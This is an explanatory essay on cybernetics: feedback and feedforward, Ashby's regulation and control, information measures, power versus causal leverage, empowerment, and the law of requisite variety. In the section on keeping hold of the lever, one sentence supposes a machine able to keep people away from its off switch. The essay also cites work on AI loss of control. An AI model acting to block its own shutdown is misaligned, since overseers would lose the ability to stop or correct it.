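# Controllability of complex systems and the law of requisite variety

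## Controllers, disturbances and goals

To control something is to bring it into a chosen condition and keep it there while other influences push it away. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room, a driver controls a car, and the pancreas controls blood sugar. Control theory, a branch of engineering, supplies the mathematics for autopilots, chemical plants and cruise control. Cybernetics is a broader and looser field. The mathematician Norbert Wiener defined it in the 1940s as the science of control and communication in animals and machines, and its founders hoped that the same concepts would apply to machines, brains and societies.

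Many of those concepts come from the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, whose *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) addresses complex systems. The parts of such a system depend on one another so closely that nobody can study it by varying one factor at a time. Ashby's best-known result, the law of requisite variety, limits what a regulator with few responses can do against many different disturbances. A thermostat that holds a living room at 20 °C and a driver who keeps a car in its lane illustrate nearly all the vocabulary needed to understand the law.

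### The parts of a control problem

The controlled system, which engineers call the plant, is the thing whose behaviour somebody wants to steer. This is the room for the thermostat, including its air, walls and radiators, and the car on the road for the driver.

Åström and Murray (2006), in the textbook *Feedback Systems*, define the state of a system as the collection of variables that is enough to predict how the system will move next. Their main example is Newton's account of the planets, whose future orbits can be worked out from their present positions and velocities, without any record of the past. A car's state includes its heading and speed as well as its position in the lane, because a car in the middle of the lane may be pointing at the ditch. Similarly, the state of the room includes the temperature of the radiators, which keep warming the air after the boiler has stopped.

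An input is a variable through which something outside the system acts on it, such as the heat from the boiler or the angle of the steering wheel. An output is a variable that an observer can measure or cares about, such as the air temperature or the distance to the lane marking. Sensors (a thermometer, the driver's eyes) measure outputs, and actuators (the boiler and its valve, the steering gear) change inputs. A disturbance is any influence that would push the outcome away from the goal if uncorrected, such as a cold night, an open window or a gust from the side. Sensor noise instead distorts the measurement, as when a lamp too close to the thermometer changes the reading but not the room temperature.

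The goal is the set of outcomes that count as acceptable. For a laboratory water bath, one of Ashby's examples, it is any temperature between 36 and 37 °C. Ashby assumes throughout that considerations outside the regulator have already fixed the goal, since the same kind of device can keep one room hot for incubating eggs and another cold for storing meat. Some later writers count choosing the goal as part of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them.

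A system can meet its goal while still moving. A driver on a winding lane keeps turning the wheel, and Ashby points out that one can describe the same trip either as a lot of movement at the wheel or as a nearly constant distance between the car and the verge.

In a 1970 paper, Conant and Ashby give three tests of how well a regulator has done: whether each outcome falls inside the goal set, whether the errors are small on average (measured by the root mean square), and whether the outcomes have low entropy, which roughly means that they vary little. The entropy test is too easy to pass on its own, since a room that stays at 12 °C day and night passes it despite being too cold. In his earlier book, Ashby had required the limits to be both narrow and in the right place.

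### Acting on the error and acting on the disturbance

The simplest way to heat a room is to put the boiler on a timer. This is open-loop control, in which the actions follow a fixed plan and nothing measures the result. It works as long as the weather is what the timer was set for.

A feedback controller chooses its actions according to the measured state or error of the system it controls. If a thermostat is set to temperature r and the room is at temperature y, the error is e = r − y. The simplest rule is on-off control, which runs the heater at full power when e is positive and shuts it off when e is negative. Because even a small error switches the heater fully on or off, the temperature swings around the target. Åström and Murray note that a good thermostat therefore switches the heater off slightly early, to allow for heat that has yet to reach the room. Proportional control sets the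 heating power to u = ke, where k is a positive constant. This makes the response to small errors small, but it usually leaves the room slightly too cool, because the heater would produce no heat if the error were zero. Adding a term that grows with the accumulated error removes this shortfall, provided the system settles to a steady state.

Feedback can succeed with little knowledge of the system. Åström and Murray simulated a car whose fuel supply depended only on the speed error and its running total. They tried masses of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 kg, and each time the car reached the new speed within about five seconds. The control rule did not include the mass, but the speed measurements were enough to correct for it. However, a badly designed feedback loop can make a stable system oscillate or run away, as when a microphone howls because the amplifier is turned up too far. Feedback also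 carries sensor noise into the controller's actions.

A feedback controller also has to wait for an error before it can act. A thermostat with only an indoor thermometer cannot respond to an open window until the air has begun to cool. *Feedforward control*, an article in the trade magazine Control Engineering, compares plain feedback to driving a bumper car in reverse, where the driver learns of each disturbance from its effect on the car. A feedforward controller measures the disturbance and counteracts it before any error appears, like a driver who faces forward and can see what is coming. Feedforward requires a good model of the system, since a correction of the wrong size or at the wrong moment may do harm. Åström and Murray advise combining the two methods. Drivers do this without thinking when they steer into a bend they can see and then correct whatever error is left.

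Ashby argues that feedback alone can never be perfect. If a thermostat held a room at exactly 20 °C through a freezing night, its thermometer would show no change, and the thermostat would have no information that the night was cold. The better the regulator works, the more it blocks its own source of information. This is rarely a problem in practice. An error of half a degree does no harm in a living room, and such small errors give the regulator the information it needs to prevent large ones. Accumulating the error, as in the car simulation, does not remove this limit, because it cancels a steady disturbance only after an error has built up.

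### Regulation and control

Ashby distinguished regulation from control, though in ordinary speech the words mean much the same. Regulation is keeping disturbances from reaching the outcome. When an air conditioner regulates well, people in a room with the blinds drawn cannot tell from the temperature what the weather is like. A tortoise's shell regulates passively by absorbing blows of every kind, while a fencer without armour regulates actively by watching the opponent and meeting each thrust with its own parry. Control is the further ability to choose which outcome occurs.

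Ashby's diagram has five elements. D is the disturbance. T is the world D acts on, meaning everything the regulator has to take as given. E is the outcome T produces. R is the regulator, which also acts on T. C is the controller, which sets the target outcome for R. Arrows run from C to R, from D to both R and T, from R to T, and from T to E. In a heated house, the householder at the dial is C, the thermostat and boiler are R, the cold night is D, the room is T, and its temperature is E. An ordinary thermostat lacks the direct arrow from D to R, so information about the cold reaches it only through T and E.

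One person can act as both C and R. A driver decides which lane to be in (C) and also steers (R), while a passenger who calls out "next exit" takes over part of C but none of the steering. Åström and Murray, like most engineers, call the device that computes the corrections the controller, but in Ashby's diagram that device belongs to R.

A small game shows how regulation and control are related. D picks a row of the table below. R sees which row it is and picks a column. The letter in the cell is the outcome.

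| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

Suppose C orders outcome a. R answers row 1 with β, row 2 with α and row 3 with γ, and the outcome is always a. If C orders b instead, R answers rows 1, 2 and 3 with α, γ and β. C can also order a sequence, such as a, b, a, c, and get it whatever rows come up, without having to look at them. If D still affected the outcome, C's order would only partly determine E. Perfect regulation by R cancels D's effect, so C's order alone determines E, which gives C full control.

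However, R must regulate perfectly for every outcome that C might want. Ashby gives a second table in which R can always force outcome a, can force b only against some of D's moves, and can never force c. Similarly, a thermostat without a dial may hold 20 °C faultlessly but gives the householder no choice of temperature.

### Measuring information

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) provides the units for measuring how much of a disturbance a regulator blocks and how much information reaches the regulator. Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, founded information theory with this paper.

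A bit is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. One toss of a fair coin yields 1 bit, and two tosses, with four possible results, yield 2. In general, learning which of N equally likely possibilities occurred yields log₂ N bits. Ashby used "variety" to mean either the number of distinguishable states in a set or the logarithm of that number.

Entropy extends the measure to possibilities that are not equally likely. It is the average uncertainty about a variable, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible values and p is the probability of each. A fair die has an entropy of log₂ 6, about 2.58 bits. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads will usually be right. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain.

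Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If someone rolls a die behind a screen and truthfully calls out "odd" or "even", the call cuts the possibilities from six to three and the uncertainty from 2.58 bits to 1.58. The call therefore carries 1 bit of information about the die.

Channel capacity is the most information that a link can carry, per use or per second. If two ships signal by lamp, on or off, in a haze that makes the receiver misread one signal in ten, each reading leaves the receiver with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about what was sent. A signal that could have carried 1 bit therefore carries at most 0.53. The loss is more than a tenth because the receiver cannot tell which signals are wrong. Shannon gave the example of a channel that carries 1,000 binary symbols a second with one error in a hundred. It delivers 919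 bits a second, not the 990 that subtracting the errors would suggest. If half the symbols arrive wrong, the channel delivers no information, even though the other half are right by chance. Shannon also proved that suitable coding can bring the error rate as close to zero as desired at any rate below capacity, but not above it.

These measures make the difference between regulation and control exact. Suppose the three rows of the game are equally likely, and C orders a, b and c equally often, independently of the row. If R always plays α, the outcome identifies the row, so it carries 1.58 bits about the disturbance and none about C's order. If R plays perfectly, the outcome carries 1.58 bits about C's order and none about the disturbance. R and T then form a channel that, in Ashby's words, "transmits fully from C while transmitting nothing from D".

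### Power or information

To control the outcome in this game, R needs to see the row and have the right move available. If R has all three moves but cannot see the row, it will produce the outcome that C ordered only one time in three. If R can see every row but cannot use column α, it will fail to produce outcome a whenever row 2 comes up. Ashby's real-life examples are a driver who lacks information about the situation because rain covers the windscreen, and a ship that lacks a variable to act on because its rudder is stuck.

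Ashby deliberately left strength out of the table, writing that in cybernetics energy is "simply taken for granted", and Åström and Murray likewise call control "an information science" at its core. The heated house partly supports this view, since the householder controls kilowatts of heat by turning a dial with one finger. But this assumes that enough energy is available, and a boiler too small for the house will not hold 20 °C in January, however good the thermometer. When the controlled system is a person, an army or a company, control is usually thought to belong to whoever can compel it. This leaves open whether control comes from power over a system, meaning the ability to make it comply by force, by sanctions or through its dependence, or from information about the system together with causal leverage, meaning access to the variables whose setting changes the outcome, however little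 effort the setting takes.

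## Power, authority and causal leverage

When a crane on a quay lifts a locomotive, who controls the lift depends on what "control" means. Compressed air supplies the energy. The port company has power over the operator because it can dismiss them. The foreman has authority, a recognised right to give orders about which load goes where, whether or not those orders have the intended effect. The operator, whose hand is on the lever, has causal leverage. Ordinary talk of "being in control" doesn't distinguish these four because they often occur together, but each can exist without the others. For example, a crane with full air pressure lifts nothing if the cab is empty, and a foreman still has the right to give orders when the wind is too loud for anyone to hear them.

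### Energy and selection in Ashby's crane

Ashby described a crane in enough detail to trace where the energy goes. Compressed air flows steadily through a narrow opening towards a bellows, and some of it escapes through a valve. The operator's lever moves the valve's plug. Raising the lever narrows the valve, so less air escapes, the pressure in the bellows rises, and the bellows push up a heavy pillar linked to the hook. The pillar also carries the lever's pivot, so as it rises it reopens the valve. The hook therefore comes to rest at a height that depends on the lever's position. With well-chosen parts, moving the lever one inch with a force of 1 lb lifts 1,000 lb by one inch at the hook.

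This is consistent with conservation of energy, because each of the two stages obeys the law separately. The operator's small effort moves the lever against friction and air pressure, and the expanding compressed air lifts the load. By setting the lever, the operator selects one of the possible heights. If the lever has 16 distinguishable positions, each setting supplies 4 bits, whatever the load weighs.

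Ashby compared the crane operator to a boy whose father does the heavy lifting for him. The comparison fits the source of energy, but a father, unlike the crane's compressed air, can refuse. If he is tired of lifting, the boy needs more than a way to show him which weight to lift next.

### Power and authority over people

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl gave social science one of its standard definitions of power, which is that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. A man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, since they would do so anyway. A police officer who makes drivers turn left at a junction where they usually go straight does have power over them.

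Dahl measured A's power over B as M = p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is the probability that B responds if A acts and p₂ is the probability that B responds if A does not. In Dahl's example, a student has a 1% chance of reading a book over the holidays, and a polite request from a professor makes no difference. If the professor threatens to fail the student, the chance rises to 99%, so M = 0.98.

M can also be negative. Dahl imagined a son who would have stayed home to mow the lawn, but who always goes swimming if his father asks him to mow it. Here M is −1, which Dahl called negative power. A father who noticed the pattern could get the lawn mowed every time by saying nothing. His request affects the son as much as it would if the son always obeyed, so he only needs to know which way the effect runs to get the lawn mowed.

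Dahl used "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably, so in his usage control without power is a contradiction. Suppose a stranger shouts to passing drivers that the bridge ahead has collapsed. Nearly all of them turn back, so Dahl's M is close to 1, although the stranger has only given them information. Settling whether control rests on power requires a narrower definition of power, one that involves overcoming resistance. The sociologist Max Weber, quoted on the website Who Rules America?, had defined power as the chance that people have to realise their own will even against the resistance of others.

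In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A. B's dependence grows the more B wants something A can grant or withhold, and shrinks as B finds other ways to get it. A house builder who can borrow from only one lender has to accept that lender's terms. If a second lender opens, the first loses power over the builder without losing any money. Emerson therefore treated power as a property of a relation and thought it close to meaningless to call someone powerful without saying over whom.

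Emerson defines authority as power that a group both backs and limits. A dean can force a lecturer to hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. But if the dean threatened to punish the lecturer for refusing to polish the dean's car, the faculty would side with the lecturer.

Authority can let its holder achieve far more than they could alone. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that political leaders owe their power to the authority and trust that get many people to collaborate with them, and much less to skill at reasoning. By contrast, Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty. A reader replied to Patel that leaders who do not understand what physics and technology make possible will not see what their authority could achieve. Even with many people's labour to direct, a leader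 still has to know which orders would bring about the intended outcome.

### Causes that someone can set

Causal leverage requires a cause that the controller can get at. The philosopher James Woodward, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others have developed an account of causes that suits this purpose, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out. Roughly, X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y. In Woodward's version, an intervention has to meet four conditions:

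- It alone fixes the value of X, overriding X's usual causes.
- It does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
- It does not itself result from something that affects Y by another route.
- It leaves Y's other causes as they were.

A barometer gives information about the weather but no leverage over it. Its needle drops before a storm because low air pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm, so pushing the needle down with a finger does not start one. The moon's gravity does cause the tides, but nobody can control it. A harbour master can use it to predict when ships can leave, but has no leverage over the water.

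Dahl's M looks like the effect of an intervention, though Dahl deliberately avoided the question of whether power is a kind of cause. The omission can matter, for example if a bystander shouts "turn left!" whenever the police officer's arm goes up. Drivers turn left far more often after a shout than at other times, so M is high, even though the shouts don't cause the turns. Dahl also required that A act before B responds and that there be some connection between them, but a prompt shout within earshot could meet both requirements. If the bystander instead tossed a coin to decide when to shout, drivers would turn left no more often after a shout than at other times. Varying an action independently of everything else that affects the outcome tests whether the action gives any leverage.

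The interventionist account says that a gardener who stops watering a plant causes its death, because watering it would have kept it alive. Some rival theories do not count this omission as a cause, because they require a cause to transfer energy or another conserved quantity to its effect. The interventionist answer is more useful for questions about control, because the gardener can decide whether the plant lives by watering it or withholding water.

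### Counting what an agent can bring about

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a way to measure leverage in bits. They wanted a quantity that any animal or robot could usefully increase when it had no particular task. They suggested that the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank and a person's bank balance are all valuable partly because they give the organism more options.

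Empowerment is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to what it later senses. If A is a sequence of actions and S is the sensor reading afterwards, then

empowerment = max I(A; S),

where I is mutual information and the maximum runs over all the ways of distributing probability among the available action sequences. Taking the maximum makes empowerment a measure of what the agent could do, even if it spends the day asleep. Empowerment is zero if nothing the agent does makes any difference to what it senses. It also leaves out effects that the agent cannot perceive. A neurosurgeon might see that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but if the patient never senses the result, it adds nothing to the patient's empowerment.

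Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain, in an introduction also titled *Empowerment*, that in a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Their example is an agent on a grid that can step north, east, south or west or stay put, and that senses which cell it is in. On an open floor, its five actions lead to five different cells, so its empowerment over one step is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corridor one cell wide, two of the moves run into a wall, which leaves three reachable cells and an empowerment of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Over two steps on the open floor, the agent has 25 sequences of actions but can reach only 13 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits.

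These figures are the same for a mouse and an elephant, provided the elephant cannot break the walls. Strength matters only if it changes which states the agent can reach or tell apart, as it can when the world is noisy and actions vary continuously. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) computes empowerment for a noisy channel with a limit on the energy of the actions. In the simplest such channel, the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + P/N) bits, where P is the average energy of the signal and N that of the noise. The capacity is 2 bits if P is 15 times N, and 3 bits if P is 63 times N. A stronger action therefore gives more leverage when there is noise, but each further bit takes about four times as much energy as the one before.

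Empowerment takes no account of what the agent wants. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) compared it with a measure based on the probability that a person would attain each of a range of possible goals. They proved that an agent can have arbitrarily large empowerment over things irrelevant to all of those goals. In their simulations of random environments, the two kinds of measure were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

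Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also proved that if someone shuffles the links between goals and outcomes, it can still be possible to tell from the outcome exactly which goal a person was pursuing, even though the person never attains it. Suppose a lift is miswired so that each button leads to a different wrong floor. A passenger who trusts the labels never arrives at the intended floor, but anyone who knows the wiring can work out which floor that was from where the passenger ends up. A passenger who learns the wiring can reach every floor, so both passengers have the same leverage, but only the second has the information to use it.

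### The argument that control does not rest on power

The view that control consists of information plus leverage, and not of power, depends on five premises.

1. *An outcome is under control if it follows the controller's choice despite disturbances.* This is Ashby's sense of the word. Someone for whom control means having the upper hand over a rival, whatever then happens, will not accept the argument from this point on.
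2. *The outcome can follow the choice only if the controller can set something that changes it.* On the interventionist account of causes this is close to a definition, and it makes leverage necessary.
3. *The controller has to know which setting produces the chosen outcome and, if the right setting depends on the disturbance, has to detect the disturbance or the resulting error.* The miswired lift supports the first half. The "if" in the second half is important, because a single setting may work against every disturbance, and then the controller has nothing to watch for.
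4. *The energy can come from somewhere else.* Ashby's crane proves this, for as long as the air supply lasts.
5. *A controller with information, leverage and a supply of energy does not also need power over the controlled system.* This is true of a crane. It is doubtful when the controlled system can refuse, or can take the lever away.

Defenders of the view can reply that power over people is a form of leverage. The professor's threat takes little effort to make, and it changes what the student does. This reply saves the argument but leaves it with little content, since "not power" would then mean only that power works through causes, like everything else. A more interesting version holds that control does not increase with power, since a controller can steer something it could never overpower and can fail to steer something it has complete power over.

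### A rider, a guard and a cage

A horse may weigh seven times as much as its rider and supplies nearly all the energy for the journey, but the rider chooses the direction, using the reins and legs. Suppose the rider has three cues: left, right and straight on. If the horse always follows them, the rider's choice carries 1.58 bits to the outcome. If the horse ignores half the cues, and picks one of the three directions at random when it does, the choice carries only a third of a bit. If it ignores them all, the choice carries nothing. The rider is equally strong in each case, and only the horse's reliability changes. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports a similar result in a model with several agents, where an agent's empowerment falls when it interacts with another agent whose behaviour it cannot accurately predict.

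Feedback can make up for some of this unreliability. A rider who sees the horse ignore a cue can repeat it, and even the half-attentive horse will take a wrong direction three times in a row only once in 27 attempts. But if the path forks at a cliff edge, there may not be time for a second cue. The case supports the view that control does not increase with power, although the rider has neither leverage nor force to fall back on once a horse has decided to bolt.

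A prison guard has keys, weapons and colleagues, and the prisoner depends on the guard for food, exercise and visits. This gives the guard almost complete control over where the prisoner is, but much less over whether the prisoner tells the truth. The guard can make the prisoner name an accomplice by threatening to cancel visits, but if the guard cannot check the name, the prisoner can end the threat by giving a false one.

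The guard can also lose power without losing strength. Emerson noted that people sometimes escape another's power by ceasing to want what the other provides. A prisoner on hunger strike has done this with food. The guard may still have the force to feed the prisoner through a tube, but no longer has the power to make the prisoner eat. A prisoner who knows that the guard smuggles phones also has some power over the guard, and subordinates in any hierarchy commonly have this kind of power.

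The cage is the hardest case for the view. The keeper of a caged lion does not need to know where the lion is, what it wants or what it will do next. The bars stop it whichever way it goes, as a tortoise's shell stops blows from any side. The law of requisite variety has a separate term for this passive blocking. On the grid, an animal on an open plain could reach any of 221 cells within ten steps (7.79 bits), but in a three-by-three cage it can reach only nine (3.17 bits). The bars therefore remove about 4.6 bits of options, even when the keeper is away. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* discusses the idea that the ability to restrict outcomes is the essence of power, and by that standard the cage is a very pure form of power.

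One reply is that the information went into building the cage. The builder needed to know only an upper limit on the lion's strength and reach, and a builder who is unsure can use thicker bars. Extra steel thus replaces information about the lion's behaviour. This works less well for an animal that can find new ways out. An ape's cage also needs a latch that the ape cannot learn to open, and thicker bars do not help with that.

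A better reply is that the cage keeps the lion inside but has no influence over which of the nine cells it is in. A keeper who wants to clean the right-hand side can wait until the lion wanders to the left and then drop a sliding door. Ashby described this kind of selection, in which one part of a system lets another run and rejects each state until an acceptable one occurs. The door holds the lion by force, but the keeper has to see which side the lion is on before dropping the door, and that takes 1 bit of information.

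Control therefore does not always need information about the controlled system's behaviour. If the goal is broad, such as "anywhere inside", and one barrier blocks every way of missing it, force and a rough upper limit on what the system can do are sufficient. A barrier alone can do less as the goal becomes narrower and changes more often.

### Keeping hold of the lever

Power matters for keeping sensors and actuators in place. The crane's lever takes 1 lb of force to move, but anyone strong enough to drag the operator out of the cab can take it over, and anyone who can shut off the compressed air can make it useless. If someone covered the cab window, the operator would still have the lever but couldn't see the load. Ashby assumes in his diagrams that the lines between the parts stay connected. If somebody wants to cut them, a lock, a fence or a police force has to protect them, and the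 protection has to be strong enough for the attacker, however light or heavy the load on the hook is. An off switch needs the same protection if the machine can keep people away from it.

Power also matters when a controller gives orders to a party that can refuse. Emerson pointed out that A's power over B shows only when A's demands go against B's wishes. A willing courier needs only an address, but a reluctant one must also be paid enough or threatened with a serious enough penalty. How much pay or how severe a penalty is needed depends on the courier's reluctance and other offers, not on the weight of the parcel.

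Using power over people can reduce it. Emerson thought that an unbalanced power relation is unstable because the stronger side's demands give the weaker side reasons to change it. The weaker side can lose interest in what the other offers, find another source for it, or join with others in the same position. It can also make itself more valuable to the stronger side, for instance by offering prestige. If the only lender in town presses a builder hard for compliance, the builder may give up building, look for credit elsewhere or organise the other borrowers, leaving the lender with less leverage later.

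## The law of requisite variety

The law of requisite variety sets a minimum on how much the outcome varies when a regulator with few responses faces many disturbances. Ashby proved it with a larger version of his table game, in which D picks a row, then R sees the row and picks a column.

### Nine disturbances and three responses

In this version D has nine moves and R has three. The letter in each cell is again the outcome. Ashby listed the columns in a different order, which doesn't affect the game.

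| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k | f | f |
| 2 | f | k | e |
| 3 | a | m | k |
| 4 | b | b | b |
| 5 | c | c | q |
| 6 | m | h | h |
| 7 | d | j | d |
| 8 | j | a | p |
| 9 | h | l | n |

The only restriction on the table is that no letter occurs twice in the same column, though some occur twice in the same row. If R gives the same response to two different disturbances, the outcomes must therefore differ.

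Suppose R's goal is to produce as few different outcomes as possible, whichever they are. R can get k each time by choosing α in row 1, β in row 2 and γ in row 3. In row 4, R has to reuse a column. Each column contains k only once, and R has already used it, so row 4 must give a different outcome.

The general proof extends this idea. Let the table have r rows and c columns, and let R's choices produce n different outcomes. Each outcome occurs at most once in a column, so it can cover at most c rows, and n outcomes can cover at most n × c rows. The outcomes must cover all r rows, so n × c must be at least r, and n must be at least r/c. Here the minimum is 9/3, or three outcomes.

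R may be unable to reach this minimum. In this table, R can reduce the number of outcomes only to five. Rows 4 and 5 each need an outcome that appears in no other row, k can cover rows 1 to 3, h can cover rows 6 and 9, and j can cover rows 7 and 8. In the earlier game with three rows and three columns, R could reach the minimum of one outcome. A designer can therefore use the law to identify when a regulator has too few responses, but a regulator with enough responses may still lack the right ones.

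### The law in bits

Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. If V_D, V_R and V_O are the varieties of the disturbances, responses and outcomes in bits, then

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R.

Doubling the number of responses adds 1 bit to V_R, so it can at best halve the number of outcomes. Ashby summed this up as "variety can destroy variety".

If the disturbances have a variety of 10 bits and the outcomes must have no more than 2, the regulator needs at least 8 bits of response. That is, a regulator facing 1,024 different disturbances needs at least 256 responses to limit the outcomes to four. Those four outcomes could still be unacceptable, because the law concerns only the number of outcomes.

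Ashby argued that a table with one disturbance and one response per turn can represent complex cases, because a single row can stand for a whole situation. A cyclist faces traffic and gusts of wind at the same time. If there are ten traffic situations and eight kinds of gust, and any gust can accompany any traffic, the table needs 80 rows. For a railway signalman, a row is a pattern of trains arriving from different directions, and a column is a pattern of signals and points. If the outcome also depends on where the trains already are, their starting positions become part of the row.

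Counting rows this way produces very large numbers, but many combinations never occur. Adams, Hitefield and colleagues (2013), in *Application of Cybernetics and Control Theory for a New Paradigm in Cybersecurity*, illustrate the difference this makes with an exercise of Ashby's. A list has ten entries, each 1, 2, 3 or 4. If the entries vary independently, there are 4¹⁰ possible lists, or 20 bits. If neighbouring entries can differ by at most one, only 21,892 lists remain, or 14.4 bits. Suppose the entries are hourly readings of the outdoor temperature on a four-point scale. If the temperature never changes by more than one point in an hour, a heating plan for the whole ten hours needs up to 5.6 fewer bits of response.

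### Why the responses have to track the disturbance

The table gives every disturbance equal weight, but some disturbances are more common than others. Ashby therefore also proved the law for entropies. H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. The proof has three steps.

1. For any given response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Anyone who knows the response is therefore at least as uncertain about the outcome as about the disturbance: H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R).
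2. The joint uncertainty about D and R is the same whichever of them one learns first: H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R). So H(D|R) = H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).
3. Learning the response cannot increase the average uncertainty about the outcome: H(E) ≥ H(E|R).

Together these give

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

The term H(R|D) measures how unpredictable the response is to someone who already knows the disturbance. It is zero if the regulator always answers a given disturbance in the same way, and the formula then has the same shape as the one for varieties. As Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso (2015) note in *Towards Quantum Cybernetics*, H(R) − H(R|D) is the mutual information between the response and the disturbance. The law can therefore be written more briefly as

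H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R).

In this form of the law, a regulator can reduce uncertainty about the outcome only to the extent that its responses carry information about the disturbance. The number of responses no longer appears.

Suppose the current carries a ferry 0, 1, 2 or 3 metres downstream of its jetty, each equally often, so H(D) is 2 bits. The pilot can compensate by aiming 0, 1, 2 or 3 metres upstream. The ferry's landing distance from the jetty is the drift minus the correction. The table compares four ways of choosing the correction, with all quantities in bits.

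| How the pilot aims | H(R) | I(D;R) | Minimum H(E) under the law | Actual H(E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always straight at the jetty | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| At random | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2.66 |
| 0 m upstream if the drift is 0 or 1 m, 2 m upstream if it is 2 or 3 m | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| By the exact drift | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A pilot who aims at random uses as many different corrections as one who knows the exact drift, but the ferry's landing place is less predictable than if the pilot had ignored the current. A pilot who can only tell a weak current from a strong one does better, using only two corrections.

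Extra responses are useful only if the system can tell when to use them. More rudder positions, for example, do not make a ship safer if the helmsman cannot see. This qualifies some advice that people often draw from the law. Heylighen and Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, recommend that a system maximise its internal variety to be ready for any contingency.

The entropy form also has a weakness, because entropy is an average over many trials and so gives little weight to rare outcomes, even serious ones. If a ferry lands safely 999 times in 1,000 and hits the pier once, the entropy is only about 0.01 bits, while the plain count gives two outcomes, or 1 bit. Girolami and colleagues point out that identifying variety with entropy requires many independent repetitions, and that a single trial, or trials that influence each other, require the plain form.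 They also conjecture that quantum correlations could help a regulator beyond the classical limit, since the quantum counterpart of H(R|D) can be negative.

### Disturbances that need no response of their own

The proofs so far assume that every disturbance needs its own response. Ashby included an exercise in which this is not true. A butler knows that one of three people is coming to dinner, but not which one. Mr A accepts only wine or sherry, Mrs B only brandy or gin, and Mr C only sherry, brandy or red wine. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. The butler can please whoever comes by serving gin to Mrs B and sherry to either man. Two responses are enough for the three disturbances because "pleased" occurs twice in the sherry column, although the formula r/c would give a minimum of 3/2 and so at least two outcomes.

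To allow for this, suppose that an outcome can occur up to k times in a column. It can then cover up to k × c rows, and the minimum number of outcomes falls to r/(kc). With K = log₂ k, the law becomes

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R − K.

For the butler, k is 2 and the minimum is 3/4, which rounds up to one outcome. The entropy form likewise becomes H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R) − K, where K is now the largest amount by which uncertainty about the outcome can fall below uncertainty about the disturbance when the response is known.

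K measures buffering, the reduction in variety that happens without any change of response. A tortoise's shell and a lion's cage work almost entirely by buffering. The lion's keeper makes no responses, so V_R is zero and K accounts for all 4.6 bits of variety that the bars remove.

A popular but mistaken version of the law leaves out K and always requires a controller to have at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. The Principia Cybernetica Web entry gives a bacterium as a counterexample. It has only two actions, speeding up or slowing down its random movements, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in an environment with many kinds of both. Moving on is a good response to any poison, so a single column of the bacterium's table contains many acceptable outcomes.

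Buffering is probably not the whole explanation, because the bacterium also chooses repeatedly, and a sequence of 20 choices between two actions has about a million possible patterns. A fair comparison has to count disturbances and responses over the same length of time. Two actions per second may be enough against a danger that develops over a minute, but of little use against one that arrives and kills within a second.

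### Regulators as communication channels

Ashby recalled in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958, reprinted 1991) that he realised only after finding the law that it was related to Shannon's tenth theorem, which is about telephone lines and telegraphs. In the theorem, an observer sees both the message sent over a noisy channel and the message that arrives, and reports the errors to the receiver over a second link, the correction channel. The theorem gives the capacity that the correction channel needs.

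In Shannon's example, a channel carries 1,000 binary symbols a second, and one in a hundred arrives wrong. The observer only has to report which symbols are wrong, because a wrong 0 must be a 1 and a wrong 1 must be a 0. Errors are rare, so a good code for their positions needs only 0.081 bits per symbol, or 81 bits a second. This equals the difference between the 1,000 bits a second that the sender supplies and the 919 that the channel delivers. Shannon proved that a correction channel with this capacity can remove all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors, and that one with less capacity cannot.

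The proof that a smaller channel is insufficient closely resembles Ashby's. If x is the message sent, y the message received and z the correction, then

H(x|y,z) ≥ H(x|y) − H(z).

A correction can reduce uncertainty by at most the amount of information it contains. In Ashby's comparison, Shannon's noise corresponds to the disturbance and the correction channel to the regulator. The message corresponds to the outcome that the regulator is meant to hold constant, so it has zero entropy.

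Krippendorff, in *Tenth Theorem of Information Theory*, calls the theorem an isomorph of Ashby's law, meaning that they have the same structure. This is true of the half of the theorem that sets a limit on what is possible. The other half guarantees success when the correction channel is large enough, and Ashby's law has no such guarantee, as the table with nine rows shows. The receiver of a telegram can also wait while the observer encodes the corrections for a long stretch of text together, which is more efficient, but a driver has to correct each skid as it happens.

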